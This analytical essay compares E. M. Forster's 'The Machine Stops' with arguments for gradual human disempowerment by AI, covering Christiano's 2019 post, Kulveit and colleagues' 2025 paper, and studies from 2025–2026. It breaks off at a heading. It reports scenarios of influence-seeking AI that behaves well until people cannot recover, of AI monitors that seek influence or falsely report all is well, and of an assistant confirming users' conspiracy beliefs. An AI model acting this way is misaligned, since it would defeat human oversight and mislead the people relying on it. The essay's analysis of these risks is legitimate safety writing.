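# E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" and the gradual disempowerment thesis

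## The story and the two arguments it is compared with

*The Machine Stops* (1909) is a science-fiction story by the English novelist E. M. Forster. It describes a future in which people live alone in underground rooms, a single worldwide system called the Machine supplies everything they need, and their civilization dies when the Machine breaks down. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite it as an early picture of people who have lost control of their world to something they built. The gradual disempowerment thesis is also about this loss of control. It holds that humanity could lose its influence over economies, cultures and states through many small steps, without a coordinated seizure of power by AI systems. The main texts arguing for the thesis are a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors.

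### Forster's story

Forster published the story in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909 and collected it in *The Eternal Moment and Other Stories* in 1928. It is a little over 12,000 words long and came out between two of his best-known novels, *A Room with a View* (1908) and *Howards End* (1910) (Jerz, *Nov. 1, 1909*). In 1947 Forster described it as a reaction to "one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells". Tearle thinks this was probably *A Modern Utopia* (1905) (*A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'*, 2021), while Glenn names *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), whose Londoners live in a multi-tiered underground city (*Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, 2019). According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, critics mostly ignored the story or treated it as a youthful folly for much of the twentieth century.

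The story opens in a hexagonal room, like a cell in a beehive, where a woman named Vashti sits in a mechanical armchair. Buttons bring her food, clothing, music, literature and a hot bath. She has no teeth or hair. She knows several thousand people, almost all of them only through the Machine, and spends her days giving and hearing short lectures and exchanging what her society calls ideas. A Central Committee publishes the only book in the room, the Book of the Machine, which tells her which button to press in any contingency. Vashti insists that she worships nothing, but she kisses the Book when she is alone.

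Her son Kuno calls from the other side of the earth and asks her to visit him, so that they can speak without the Machine between them. He also says he would like to see the earth's surface. Both wishes shock her. On her first attempt at the journey, she looks into the tunnel outside her room and retreats. When she does go, she finds the air-ship flight an ordeal. Sunlight nearly touches her face, an attendant puts out a hand to steady her, and she shuts the blinds on the Himalayas, the Caucasus and Greece because they give her no ideas.

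When she arrives, Kuno tells her that he has been to the surface since they last spoke, and that the Committee has threatened him with Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface, where everyone assumes that the air kills. His offence is that he found his own way up. Anyone may apply for a respirator and an Egression-permit, and lecturers sometimes do. Kuno began by walking up and down a railway platform to recover a sense of what "near" and "far" meant. He then realised that the workmen who built the city must have had ventilation shafts, and he found one behind the tiles of a railway tunnel. He trained for the climb by holding a pillow at arm's length. At the top of the shaft he jumped in the dark for the handle of a metal stopper, and the air pressure from below blew him and the stopper out on to the grass of Wessex.

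He lay there in a hollow that slowly filled with escaped air, and at sunset he saw low hills from its rim. He tells his mother that people made the Machine to do their will and can no longer make it do so. He says the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest, came up the shaft as long white worms and dragged him back underground, along with every loose object in the hollow. A woman ran to help him, he says, and a worm killed her. Vashti is certain that no life higher than ferns and grass survives on the surface, and she decides he is mad and leaves.

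Two reforms follow over the next few years. The first abolishes respirators, which ends lawful visits to the surface. A few lecturers complain, until they find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when compiled from earlier ones. The second brings back religion, though people carefully avoid the word. They pray to whichever part of the Machine impresses them most, and anyone who refuses to join in risks Homelessness. Forster's narrator says that the Central Committee announced both changes but caused neither. By this time, nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole.

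Kuno, who now lives near his mother, Vashti, calls to tell her that the Machine is stopping, and she laughs. Gasping sounds have begun to interrupt the recorded music, the bath water stinks and the artificial fruit is mouldy. People complain and then grow used to it. Later the beds fail to appear, the light dims and the communication system goes dead all over the world. Vashti opens her door on a tunnel full of dying people and finds Kuno in the dark. He tells her that he has met people who live on the surface and who will carry on. She fears that some fool will start the Machine again, but he says that this will never happen because humanity has learnt its lesson. An air-ship crashes through the city, and the two glimpse open sky before they die.

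Comfort and habit are the main reasons most people in the story no longer want to leave, but their society also relies on force, which a short retelling can easily understate. The bones of those expelled after a "Great Rebellion" still lie around the exits as a warning, and infants are examined at birth and killed if they seem likely to grow too strong. This force matters when comparing the story with arguments in which people lose control without being coerced.

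### Two arguments about losing control to AI

Both arguments depend on the idea of alignment, the degree to which a system does what people want. Engineers usually apply the word to a single AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to institutions, so a market or a government can be more or less aligned with the people who live under it. Both arguments also start from dissatisfaction with the familiar takeover scenario, in which AI systems acting against people seize control relatively suddenly.

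In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano expects failure to come in two parts. The first, "going out with a whimper", starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test different ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, but there is no similar score for helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for her. Machine learning widens the gap between these two kinds of goal because it trains systems by repeated adjustment against a score. Society therefore comes to pursue proxies, measurable stand-ins for the things people care about, such as reported crime in place of actual crime or wealth on paper in place of control over resources. As optimization becomes more powerful, the proxies diverge from the goals, and human intentions have less and less effect on where society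 goes. The second part, "going out with a bang", concerns influence-seeking systems. Training may produce systems that aim to expand their own influence, and these would score well because performing well is a sensible way to gain influence. Such systems would behave well until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automated systems, since good behaviour would then no longer serve their aim.

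Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims. Economies, states and other large social systems are now fairly well aligned with human interests, but they are not guaranteed to stay so. People keep them aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. If AI reduces that need, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Misalignment in one system also spreads to others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the rules it operates under. If misalignment goes far enough in several systems at once, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive.

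The two arguments overlap, and the 2025 paper lists Christiano's post among its predecessors. The second half of Christiano's scenario requires AI systems that want influence, and it ends in something close to a takeover. The 2025 paper requires no such motive. According to the summary of Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, people would lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told. This makes the paper's argument harder to answer with better engineering of individual systems. It also makes the argument depend more on claims about institutions, which can be disputed on economic and political grounds.

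Neither the post nor the paper, including its long list of references, mentions Forster or his story. Any resemblance is therefore not evidence of direct borrowing, but it is not fully independent support either, because the story has circulated among people who write about AI for at least a decade.

### Earlier uses of the story in writing on AI

The most prominent of these people is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell discussed the story on a podcast with Sam Harris (2016) and returned to it in the last chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on how to keep advanced AI under control. He uses it to illustrate enfeeblement, the loss of human skill and will through reliance on machines. Russell estimates that the more than a hundred billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years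 on teaching and learning, or roughly ten years each. This effort was necessary because, until now, a civilization could survive only if each generation passed its knowledge on to the next. If machines can store that knowledge and run things themselves, people no longer have a practical reason to make the effort. Studying for years to acquire a skill that machines already have may seem pointless to any one person, but if everybody reasons this way, the species loses its autonomy.

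In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell called the story "a pretty good exploration" of this problem and joked that Forster had invented the online course in 1909. The joke fits, since Vashti's society does little except lecture and listen. Russell ranked a future without purpose as a disaster alongside nuclear war and climate change, and wondered what kind of education could keep people curious once curiosity had no practical use.

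The story contains both enfeeblement and disempowerment, which are easy to confuse but can occur separately. A population could remain skilled and energetic and still lose its influence if employers and governments no longer needed it. People could also let their abilities decay while machines went on serving them faithfully. Russell has this second case in mind. *Human Compatible* imagines well-designed machines that insist on people keeping responsibility for their own lives, and "myopic, lazy humans" who overrule them. It therefore proposes a cultural remedy rather than a technical one.

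The book's choice of quotation fits this reading. It reproduces most of Kuno's speech against the Machine, including his complaint that the Machine has paralysed people's bodies and wills, but an ellipsis removes a clause about worship and two short sentences. One is "The Machine develops — but not on our lines", and the other says that the Machine proceeds towards a goal that is not ours. These two sentences add little for a reader interested in enfeeblement, but for one interested in gradual disempowerment they are probably the most important in the speech, because they describe a system that is still growing and is no longer under anyone's control.

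Others have used the story more loosely. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Will our future resemble the fearful outcome in the E.M. Forster essay*, a respondent to a November 2023 survey quoted the same speech and feared that AI would speed up the damage social media had done to direct conversation. The Cosmos Institute, in *The Machine Stops*, presents Vashti as an example of passivity and dependence and asks whether AI will lead to freedom or control. Xing (2026) comes closest to the disempowerment literature in *Before the Machine Stops*, arguing that the story is most relevant to alignment, in a sense wider than the technical one, and setting aside the usual praise of Forster for foreseeing the internet and video calls.

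Daniel Solove's essay *A Century Ago* treats the story as a forecast that is now coming true. It also says that the earth's surface has become unlivable, which is what Vashti believes. Kuno, however, comes back with an account of ferns, living hills and a woman who ran to help him, and the outer air hurts him badly but does not kill him in the hours he spends there. Forster offers only Kuno's word for the people on the surface. Still, a summary that calls the surface unlivable rules out the possibility that the underground society was wrong to think it needed the Machine.

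### What a story can and cannot show

Solove calls the story a prediction, which invites an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in a 2007 essay on generalizing from fictional evidence. Yudkowsky complained that people discuss AI as if films like *The Terminator* were recorded cases. Authors choose events to suit the story, so an event in a story is no evidence of how often such events happen in the world. Forster is a clear example, since he was answering a utopia and needed the Machine to fail.

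Detail makes the problem worse, because a scenario with many particulars is less probable than any one of them alone, yet most readers find it more believable. If a story depends on five developments, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. Christiano concedes the general point about the 2019 post, writing that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". Wei Dai, commenting on the post, worried that telling one vivid story about AI risk might lead people to think that what it describes is the main or only thing to worry about.

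Something similar happened to Christiano's post. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, objected that its wording led readers to suppose that robot armies never seize control in Christiano's scenarios, and cited a *Vox* article as an example. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state. Readers had evidently remembered the image of a quiet decline better than the second half of the argument, even though the post was non-fiction and its author was available to correct them.

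Fiction can still help here. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell remarked that people learn about one another partly by reading novels, where they can watch characters make choices and sometimes see why. He was discussing how machines might learn human preferences, but the point also applies to Forster's readers. Much of the disagreement over gradual disempowerment is about whether people would notice it, mind it or do anything about it, and a novelist's sense of motive can help with those questions. A story can also serve as a counterexample to the claim that no society could ever drift into dependence on a system it does not understand, provided that the story is believable and each step follows from the last.

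Forster's steps do not always follow from one another. The narrator attributes the Machine's growth to an "invincible pressure, which came no one knew whither", which does not supply a mechanism. Elsewhere the motives are plain enough to look for in real institutions, as with the lecturers who give up the sea for lectures about lectures on the sea. A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent, make it vivid or suggest a mechanism to test, but judging how likely the sequence is requires other evidence. Kulveit and colleagues propose some, including labour's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

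## What moves control from people to the system

Nobody in Forster's story sets out to take control away from people. The narrator compares the Central Committee, the nearest thing to a government, to the kings of earlier centuries, who declared wars without really causing them. The Committee yields to "some invincible pressure", a new pressure follows each time it yields, and people call the result progress.

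In the story, this pressure seems to come partly from people's own tastes. Both of the Committee's reforms were popular before it announced them. Advanced thinkers already found trips to the surface vulgar, and many people had worshipped the Machine in private for years. The narrator traces these tastes to a "desire for comfort" in which humanity had "over-reached itself".

Comfort explains why people accept each new service, but not why they cannot go back. Forster shows the Machine becoming harder to change as its parts come to depend on one another. Vashti finds her bed too large, but complaining is pointless because every bed in the world is the same size, and a second size would mean vast alterations to the Machine. The air-ships date from an age when people liked to travel. They still cross the sky on a fixed pattern, many of them empty, because running the service is easier than stopping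 or reducing it. Some people later suggest abolishing it, but nothing happens because the air-ships have "somehow worked themselves into the Machine's system".

The society also selects people to suit the Machine. When Kuno asks to become a father, the Committee refuses because he is the wrong type, and the killing of strong infants has the same purpose. Over generations, this leaves fewer people who might want to live differently. It may be the story's most effective form of lock-in, because it changes the standard by which people judge their lives. Kulveit and colleagues notice a related difficulty with culture, which shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. People's approval of a culture is therefore weak evidence that it serves them.

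### Proxies and competition

Comfort matters less in the two arguments about AI. Christiano's explanation starts with proxies. For example, a city might judge its police by the number of complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. At first the police can improve both figures by preventing crime. But a wide enough search for ways to improve them will also turn up hiding failures and discouraging complaints, and Christiano expects automated law enforcement to end up doing both. Similarly, a company's profit reflects its value to customers until manipulating customers and capturing regulators pays better than serving customers. In a comment on Christiano's post, Donald Hobson imagined an AI system that controls a city's traffic lights and has to minimise jams. It sends drivers round in circles, because a moving car does not count as part of a jam.

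Hobson was not especially alarmed by this. Systems that learn by trial and error must make mistakes before they learn to avoid them, so he expected public anger to slow their spread and thought the outcome would be no worse aligned than modern capitalism. Christiano accepts part of the comparison, writing that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying. They disagree about what happens later, when people have to repair proxies as fast as more capable systems find ways around them.

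Forster describes a milder version of the same gap. The Machine's screens transmit only a general idea of a face, just as the makers of artificial fruit leave out the bloom on a grape, and Vashti considers this "good enough". People accept a poor substitute and forget the original, but nobody in the story is maximising a score, so nothing pushes the substitute further from the original.

A society that noticed this happening might try to slow down. Christiano thinks some states would, and that they would quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to companies. If AI systems choose investments and suppliers better and faster than managers do, a company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that does not. AI labour also has cost advantages, because a company can copy a trained system but has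 to train each new employee, and because minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions for human workers have few equivalents for AI. States have comparable reasons to automate defence and administration. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues (2024) on rivalry between states: "under competitive conditions, what is effective becomes mandatory".

In its profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems and sees the share price collapse, because their strategy was better. The board keeps its legal authority, but using it does the company serious harm. Forster's Committee is in a similar position, but the pressure on the board comes from identifiable sources, investors and rival firms, and would weaken if all the rivals accepted the same limits. This is one reason to ask for a joint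 slowdown rather than a voluntary one by a single company. The industry was split over such a proposal in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

The story has no rivals of this kind. One Machine covers the whole earth, and Peking is just like Shrewsbury, so nobody would fall behind anybody else by giving up a convenience. The story therefore cannot illustrate competition, which both arguments rely on heavily, but it does raise the question of whether comfort and lock-in would be enough on their own. If they were, people would still drift into dependence even after a worldwide agreement ended the competition. Kulveit and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They write that few people have access to unlimited patience and affection from others, and that AI companions can supply both. In the story, Vashti, who rarely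 meets anyone, has a friend "who was a specialist in sympathy". People take up AI companions because they enjoy them, without any competitor forcing them to.

### Why institutions have needed people

Competition might lead people to hand over their work, and Kulveit and colleagues use the idea of implicit alignment to explain why people would lose power along with it. In their example, people in rich countries can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas, most of them acting out of self-interest, find it worthwhile to supply it. The suppliers do so because customers have money to pay for it, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, payment for labour makes up about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) measured by income, a share that has been fairly stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%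 of GDP measured by spending. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink relative to the economy, and so would the consumer spending from which companies learn what people want.

Governments also rely on citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies. Even a totalitarian government needs human police, who may refuse an order. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence pushed states to educate their populations and extend political rights. They compare a highly automated state to a rentier state, which lives largely on oil revenue or other income besides taxes on its citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

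The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but it also kept taxing its citizens heavily, so its example does not show whether democracy can survive when the state doesn't rely on its citizens' taxes. Rentier states also still need human soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could reduce this need too, through automated surveillance and weapons, which would make an automated state less dependent on its people than any oil state has been.

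People could lose this kind of leverage while growing richer. In an example with invented numbers, the government taxes all income at 30% and workers' only income is their wages.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 100 |
| Total tax revenue | 30 | 300 |
| Tax paid by workers | 18 | 30 |
| Workers' share of tax revenue | 60% | 10% |

Wages rise by two thirds and workers take home 70 instead of 42, but their share of tax revenue falls from 60% to 10%. The tax rate does not affect that share, because under a flat tax on all income, the workers' share of revenue equals the share of output that goes to wages.

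The table probably understates the change. Before automation, a general strike would halt most production, so the government would lose much more than the 18 that workers pay directly. After automation, if the machines can keep running without workers, a strike would cost the government only 30 out of 300.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay comfortable if workers owned shares in the automated companies or the government shared out the proceeds, but they doubt that either would preserve people's influence. On ownership, they cite Millidge (2025), who points out that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Under redistribution, citizens who live on state payments depend on the government, which no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden,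 because it protects people from the economy by making them rely more heavily on the state staying aligned.

### Getting richer and losing influence

Workers in the example suffer what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They live better than before but have less say in what the economy produces and less influence over the government. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer reliably meet their basic needs, and it could follow even if their wages never fell. Suppose the workers originally spend 30 of their take-home pay of 42 on food, housing and energy. AI companies then compete for land and electricity until the same necessities cost 80. The workers now take home 70 and cannot afford them, even though the economy has grown tenfold. Entertainment might remain very cheap throughout.

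Rising wages are weak evidence that people are keeping their influence. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a time as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Vashti's position resembles relative disempowerment for most of the story. She can get food, medicine and music by pressing a button, but she cannot exchange her bed for a smaller one.

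### Competence and leverage

Kuno comes close to describing implicit alignment. He tells his mother that people exist only as blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die", which implies that it still needs them. Kuno is angry and may be wrong, but other details support him. Most of the passengers on Vashti's air-ship are young men travelling from the public nurseries to fill the rooms of people who have died. Another passenger is going home from Sumatra, where he was sent to father children. Deaths are not allowed to exceed births, so Vashti's requests for euthanasia fail. People also still carry out duties on the Machine, with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence".

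The Machine needs Forster's people, but they have almost no influence over it. This is a difficulty for the idea of implicit alignment, which assumes that being needed gives people influence. The same difficulty arises when Kulveit and colleagues write that people might come to live like "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems that they neither understand nor influence. A cattle farm needs cattle, but the cattle have no say in how it runs. Being needed may be enough to get people fed, but to have influence they must also be able to refuse, preferably together, and know what to ask for in return. No one in Vashti's city thinks of stopping work or understands the whole Machine well enough to propose running it differently.

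Forster's people have lost competence, while the people in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario lose leverage. Either loss can happen without the other for a while, but this is less likely over a generation. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for when companies and students expect AI to take over a task and so stop paying for training in it, sometimes before AI can do it. So a loss of leverage, even one that is only expected, leads to a loss of competence. The reverse can happen too, since unskilled workers are usually easier to replace. Nothing has replaced Forster's people, but they lack the understanding and will to use the leverage they still have.

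The distinction affects which remedies would work. Russell's proposal to keep people curious and capable would have helped Vashti, but it would not give a company a reason to hire someone whose work AI does more cheaply. A guaranteed share of national income would support that person but would not teach anyone how the power station works.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Measurements of how much work AI can take over have changed quickly. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, most of them samples of work professionals had already done. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. They gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and human evaluators compared the results with the professional's work. An agent's automation rate is the percentage of projects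 on which its work was at least as good as the professional's, meaning a reasonable client would have accepted it. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%.

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a new model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the index, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

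The index omits a great deal of work, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labour, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also measures what agents can do, which may be far from what employers have handed over to them. Labour's share of GDP would be a better guide to how much they have handed over, but the 60% figure rests on data published in 2024, before these agents existed, so it cannot show their effect, though it can serve as a baseline for later comparison.

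That share stayed stable through a century of automation, which is an argument against the thesis. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete for the complex ones too. The index gives their reply some support, because the agents have to complete whole projects in 23 categories of work. In software, Anthropic has said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), although that figure does not measure who decided what to build.

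Later that November, AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions, as well as work, to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both said people should stay in charge.

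Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

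The reasoning Mills describes does not depend on competition, and it appeals to something more important than comfort. A world government with no rivals might still hand a decision to AI because doing so would save lives. Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a single task but harder to apply to many tasks added together. In the tax example, the workers' share of revenue falls to 10% even though the machines only complete tasks and govern nobody. Amodei relies on democratic processes to set the limits. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, those processes get part of their strength from the state's need for workers and taxpayers, and automation would weaken that need.

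## Why faults and warnings do not lead to correction

Democratic processes can limit a technology only if people notice problems and can make somebody with power act. In Forster's story people do notice, at least at first, and complain.

### Complaints and habituation

Vashti hears gasping sighs in the symphonies of the Brisbane school and reports them to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a remedy "shortly". When the sighs continue, she threatens to go to the Central Committee, but it accepts no personal complaints. She has to complain through the Mending Apparatus committee, which says it will forward her complaint when its turn comes. She asks whether others have complained, and the committee refuses to answer because the question is "unmechanical".

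The Committee of the Mending Apparatus refuses to tell Vashti whether others have complained, and this may do more harm than its delay in dealing with her complaint. A friend of hers hears a jarring noise and cannot tell whether it comes from the wall or from inside the friend's head. Neither can find out whether thousands of others have the same trouble, so Vashti concludes that she is uniquely unfortunate. The committee is responsible for repairs and also collects the complaints, so it controls which of its own failures the Central Committee hears about.

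People eventually stop complaining about the Machine's faults. Vashti comes to hear the sigh in her music as part of the melody, and people accept faulty rhymes from the poetry machine. Each defect is small enough to tolerate, and accepting it lowers the standard by which people judge the next. Discontent keeps growing only when the beds fail all over the world, and then people look for a saboteur who wants to make himself king.

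Christiano expects something similar, with strong popular pressure for reform that is mostly badly directed. There may also be no single point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. But the reason is different. Forster's characters can hear and smell the defects, whereas in Christiano's scenario the signs that people rely on stay good because automated systems are optimizing them. People do get richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. To recognize the problem, people would have to distrust good news, which is harder than heeding the accurate warnings that Forster's characters ignore.

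*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people object when an AI system misleads them. It studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. Language models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. The most common severe rating was for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief in an elaborate conspiracy. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle received a moderate or severe rating in at least one of the three categories,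 compared with under 1% of those on software development.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had gone against their own values on Claude's advice, often with regret. Users seem to have marked down advice they came to regret, but not conversations that left them with false beliefs they still held.

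A company that trained its models directly on such ratings would probably make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts written to invite disempowering answers. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest. This selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so the preference model neither aggravated nor corrected the problem.

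The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year. The cause is unclear. Different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The data cover single conversations with one company's product, so they cannot show whether anyone loses influence over several years.

### Repairing the repair system

When something goes wrong, people in the story usually say that the Mending Apparatus will deal with it. Eventually its Committee confesses that the Apparatus itself needs repair. Nobody can repair it, as Forster has already explained. The Machine's designers left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion, and the better people knew their own duties, the less they understood their neighbours'. The confession calms everyone. A popular lecturer says that the Apparatus has treated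 people so well in the past that they should wait patiently for its recovery, and his distant audience applauds.

Christiano describes a similar problem with proxies. At first people can correct a bad proxy by recognising the problem, choosing a better measure and restricting the worst abuses. As the systems become more complex, finding the right correction becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people automate that task too. Suppose a city discovers that its automated police are hiding complaints and sets up an automated auditor to find them. If the city judges the auditor by how many hidden complaints it reports, the auditor can improve its score by reporting trivial ones, so this measure is also a bad proxy.

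The same difficulty affects what Christiano calls "immune systems", meaning attempts to detect and suppress AI systems that seek influence. These work only while the detector understands more than the system it checks. Once AI systems can outthink people, the detector must also be an AI system, and its training may lead it to seek influence too.

The Mending Apparatus has no such desire and simply wears out. Its Committee also admits the fault, late but truthfully. A compromised immune system might keep reporting that all was well, and then people would not get even this late warning.

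Good repairs can also leave people unprepared for larger failures. Christiano points out that people who quickly stop small failures may never see a medium-sized one, which could have persuaded them to pay for expensive precautions. This fits Vashti's irritation when she tells the Committee, "Things are always put right at once". That seems to have been true for as long as she can remember, so her society has had no practice in dealing with a lasting fault.

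### Losing independent knowledge

Abolishing respirators removes the last lawful way to check what lecturers say about the earth's surface. One of the most advanced lecturers welcomes the change and tells his audience to prefer second-hand ideas or, if possible, tenth-hand ones. They should learn about the French Revolution through what he thinks Enicharmon thought Urizen thought, and so on back through Carlyle to Mirabeau. He refers to ten great minds but names only nine, including himself, and the audience applauds tremendously.

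He claims that the intermediaries will correct one another. Errors tend to cancel out when several people have observed the same event independently, but in a chain where each person knows only what the previous one said, nobody can correct anything. If each of nine people passed on a detail correctly 90% of the time, it would reach the audience intact only about 39% of the time. Kuno gets one useful fact from a lecture, that darkness will come early because the sun is in Scorpio, and he can use it only because he is outside.

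Kulveit and colleagues describe a comparable loop in which material produced by AI systems becomes training data for later ones. Their example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting now produce the same behaviour in other companies' models. The paper acknowledges that the harm was small. A more serious version would arise if officials could review an AI system's decisions only with the help of another AI system.

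Budzyń and colleagues (2025) directly measured what can happen to doctors' independent judgment after AI is introduced. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that they looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

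The study did not assign doctors to AI at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. It was the only direct evidence of deskilling that the review's search found, and other work points against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, finds that study's results reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a report on a prospective trial, still describes the evidence as scarce.

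Losing a skill is also different from losing influence. Sharma and colleagues do not count people as disempowered because they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Losing a skill would count if people needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A doctor needs this kind of skill to judge whether the AI has missed something.

The Polish centres could detect a decline because their doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI. If every procedure had used it, the centres would have had nothing to compare. Respirators made a similar comparison possible in the story, even though few people used them.

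Kulveit and colleagues recognise that there are few outside reference points for judging whether a whole society still serves people, and they propose several measures. For the economy, they suggest tracking labour's share of income, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content people still create and how common and deep relationships with AI are. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

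These measures are themselves proxies, so Christiano's argument applies to them too. A legislature that wanted a better score could pass shorter laws and leave the details to an automated agency. Using many measures would make this harder, as would having people collect some of them without AI. Even so, people in a society that published such figures would have an advantage over Vashti, who could not find out whether anyone else had complained.

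### Institutions that weaken one another

Outside the story, someone whose complaint to one institution fails can try another. Citizens can ask the state to regulate a company, and journalists can embarrass a government. Forster's characters have no other institution to turn to, because the Machine supplies their goods, carries out their government's decisions and transmits all their culture. Kulveit and colleagues are writing about a world with separate institutions, so they have to explain why those institutions would fail together.

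Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between institutions can spread harm as easily as they can prevent it. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. This example only partly supports their case, because many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public places. But those restrictions depended on doctors, courts and voters who did not rely on the industry. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken such groups at around the same time, because companies, governments and individuals each have their own reasons to adopt it.

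Using one institution to fix problems in another can also shift the burden to the first, as when redistribution makes citizens dependent on the state. If a government protects people from AI-made propaganda by deciding which content they may see, citizens must trust it to allow criticism of itself. Giving voters more direct control over the government would reduce the risk that it censors its critics, but it would also let manipulated public opinion become law more quickly.

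The argument is weaker if institutions change at very different speeds. A court system that still relied on human judges might restrain an economy that had largely stopped relying on human workers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the speeds may differ but reply that whoever gains power in one area will have a growing incentive to use it in the others. The slower institutions therefore need protection early, while they are still independent enough to resist.

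### The use of force

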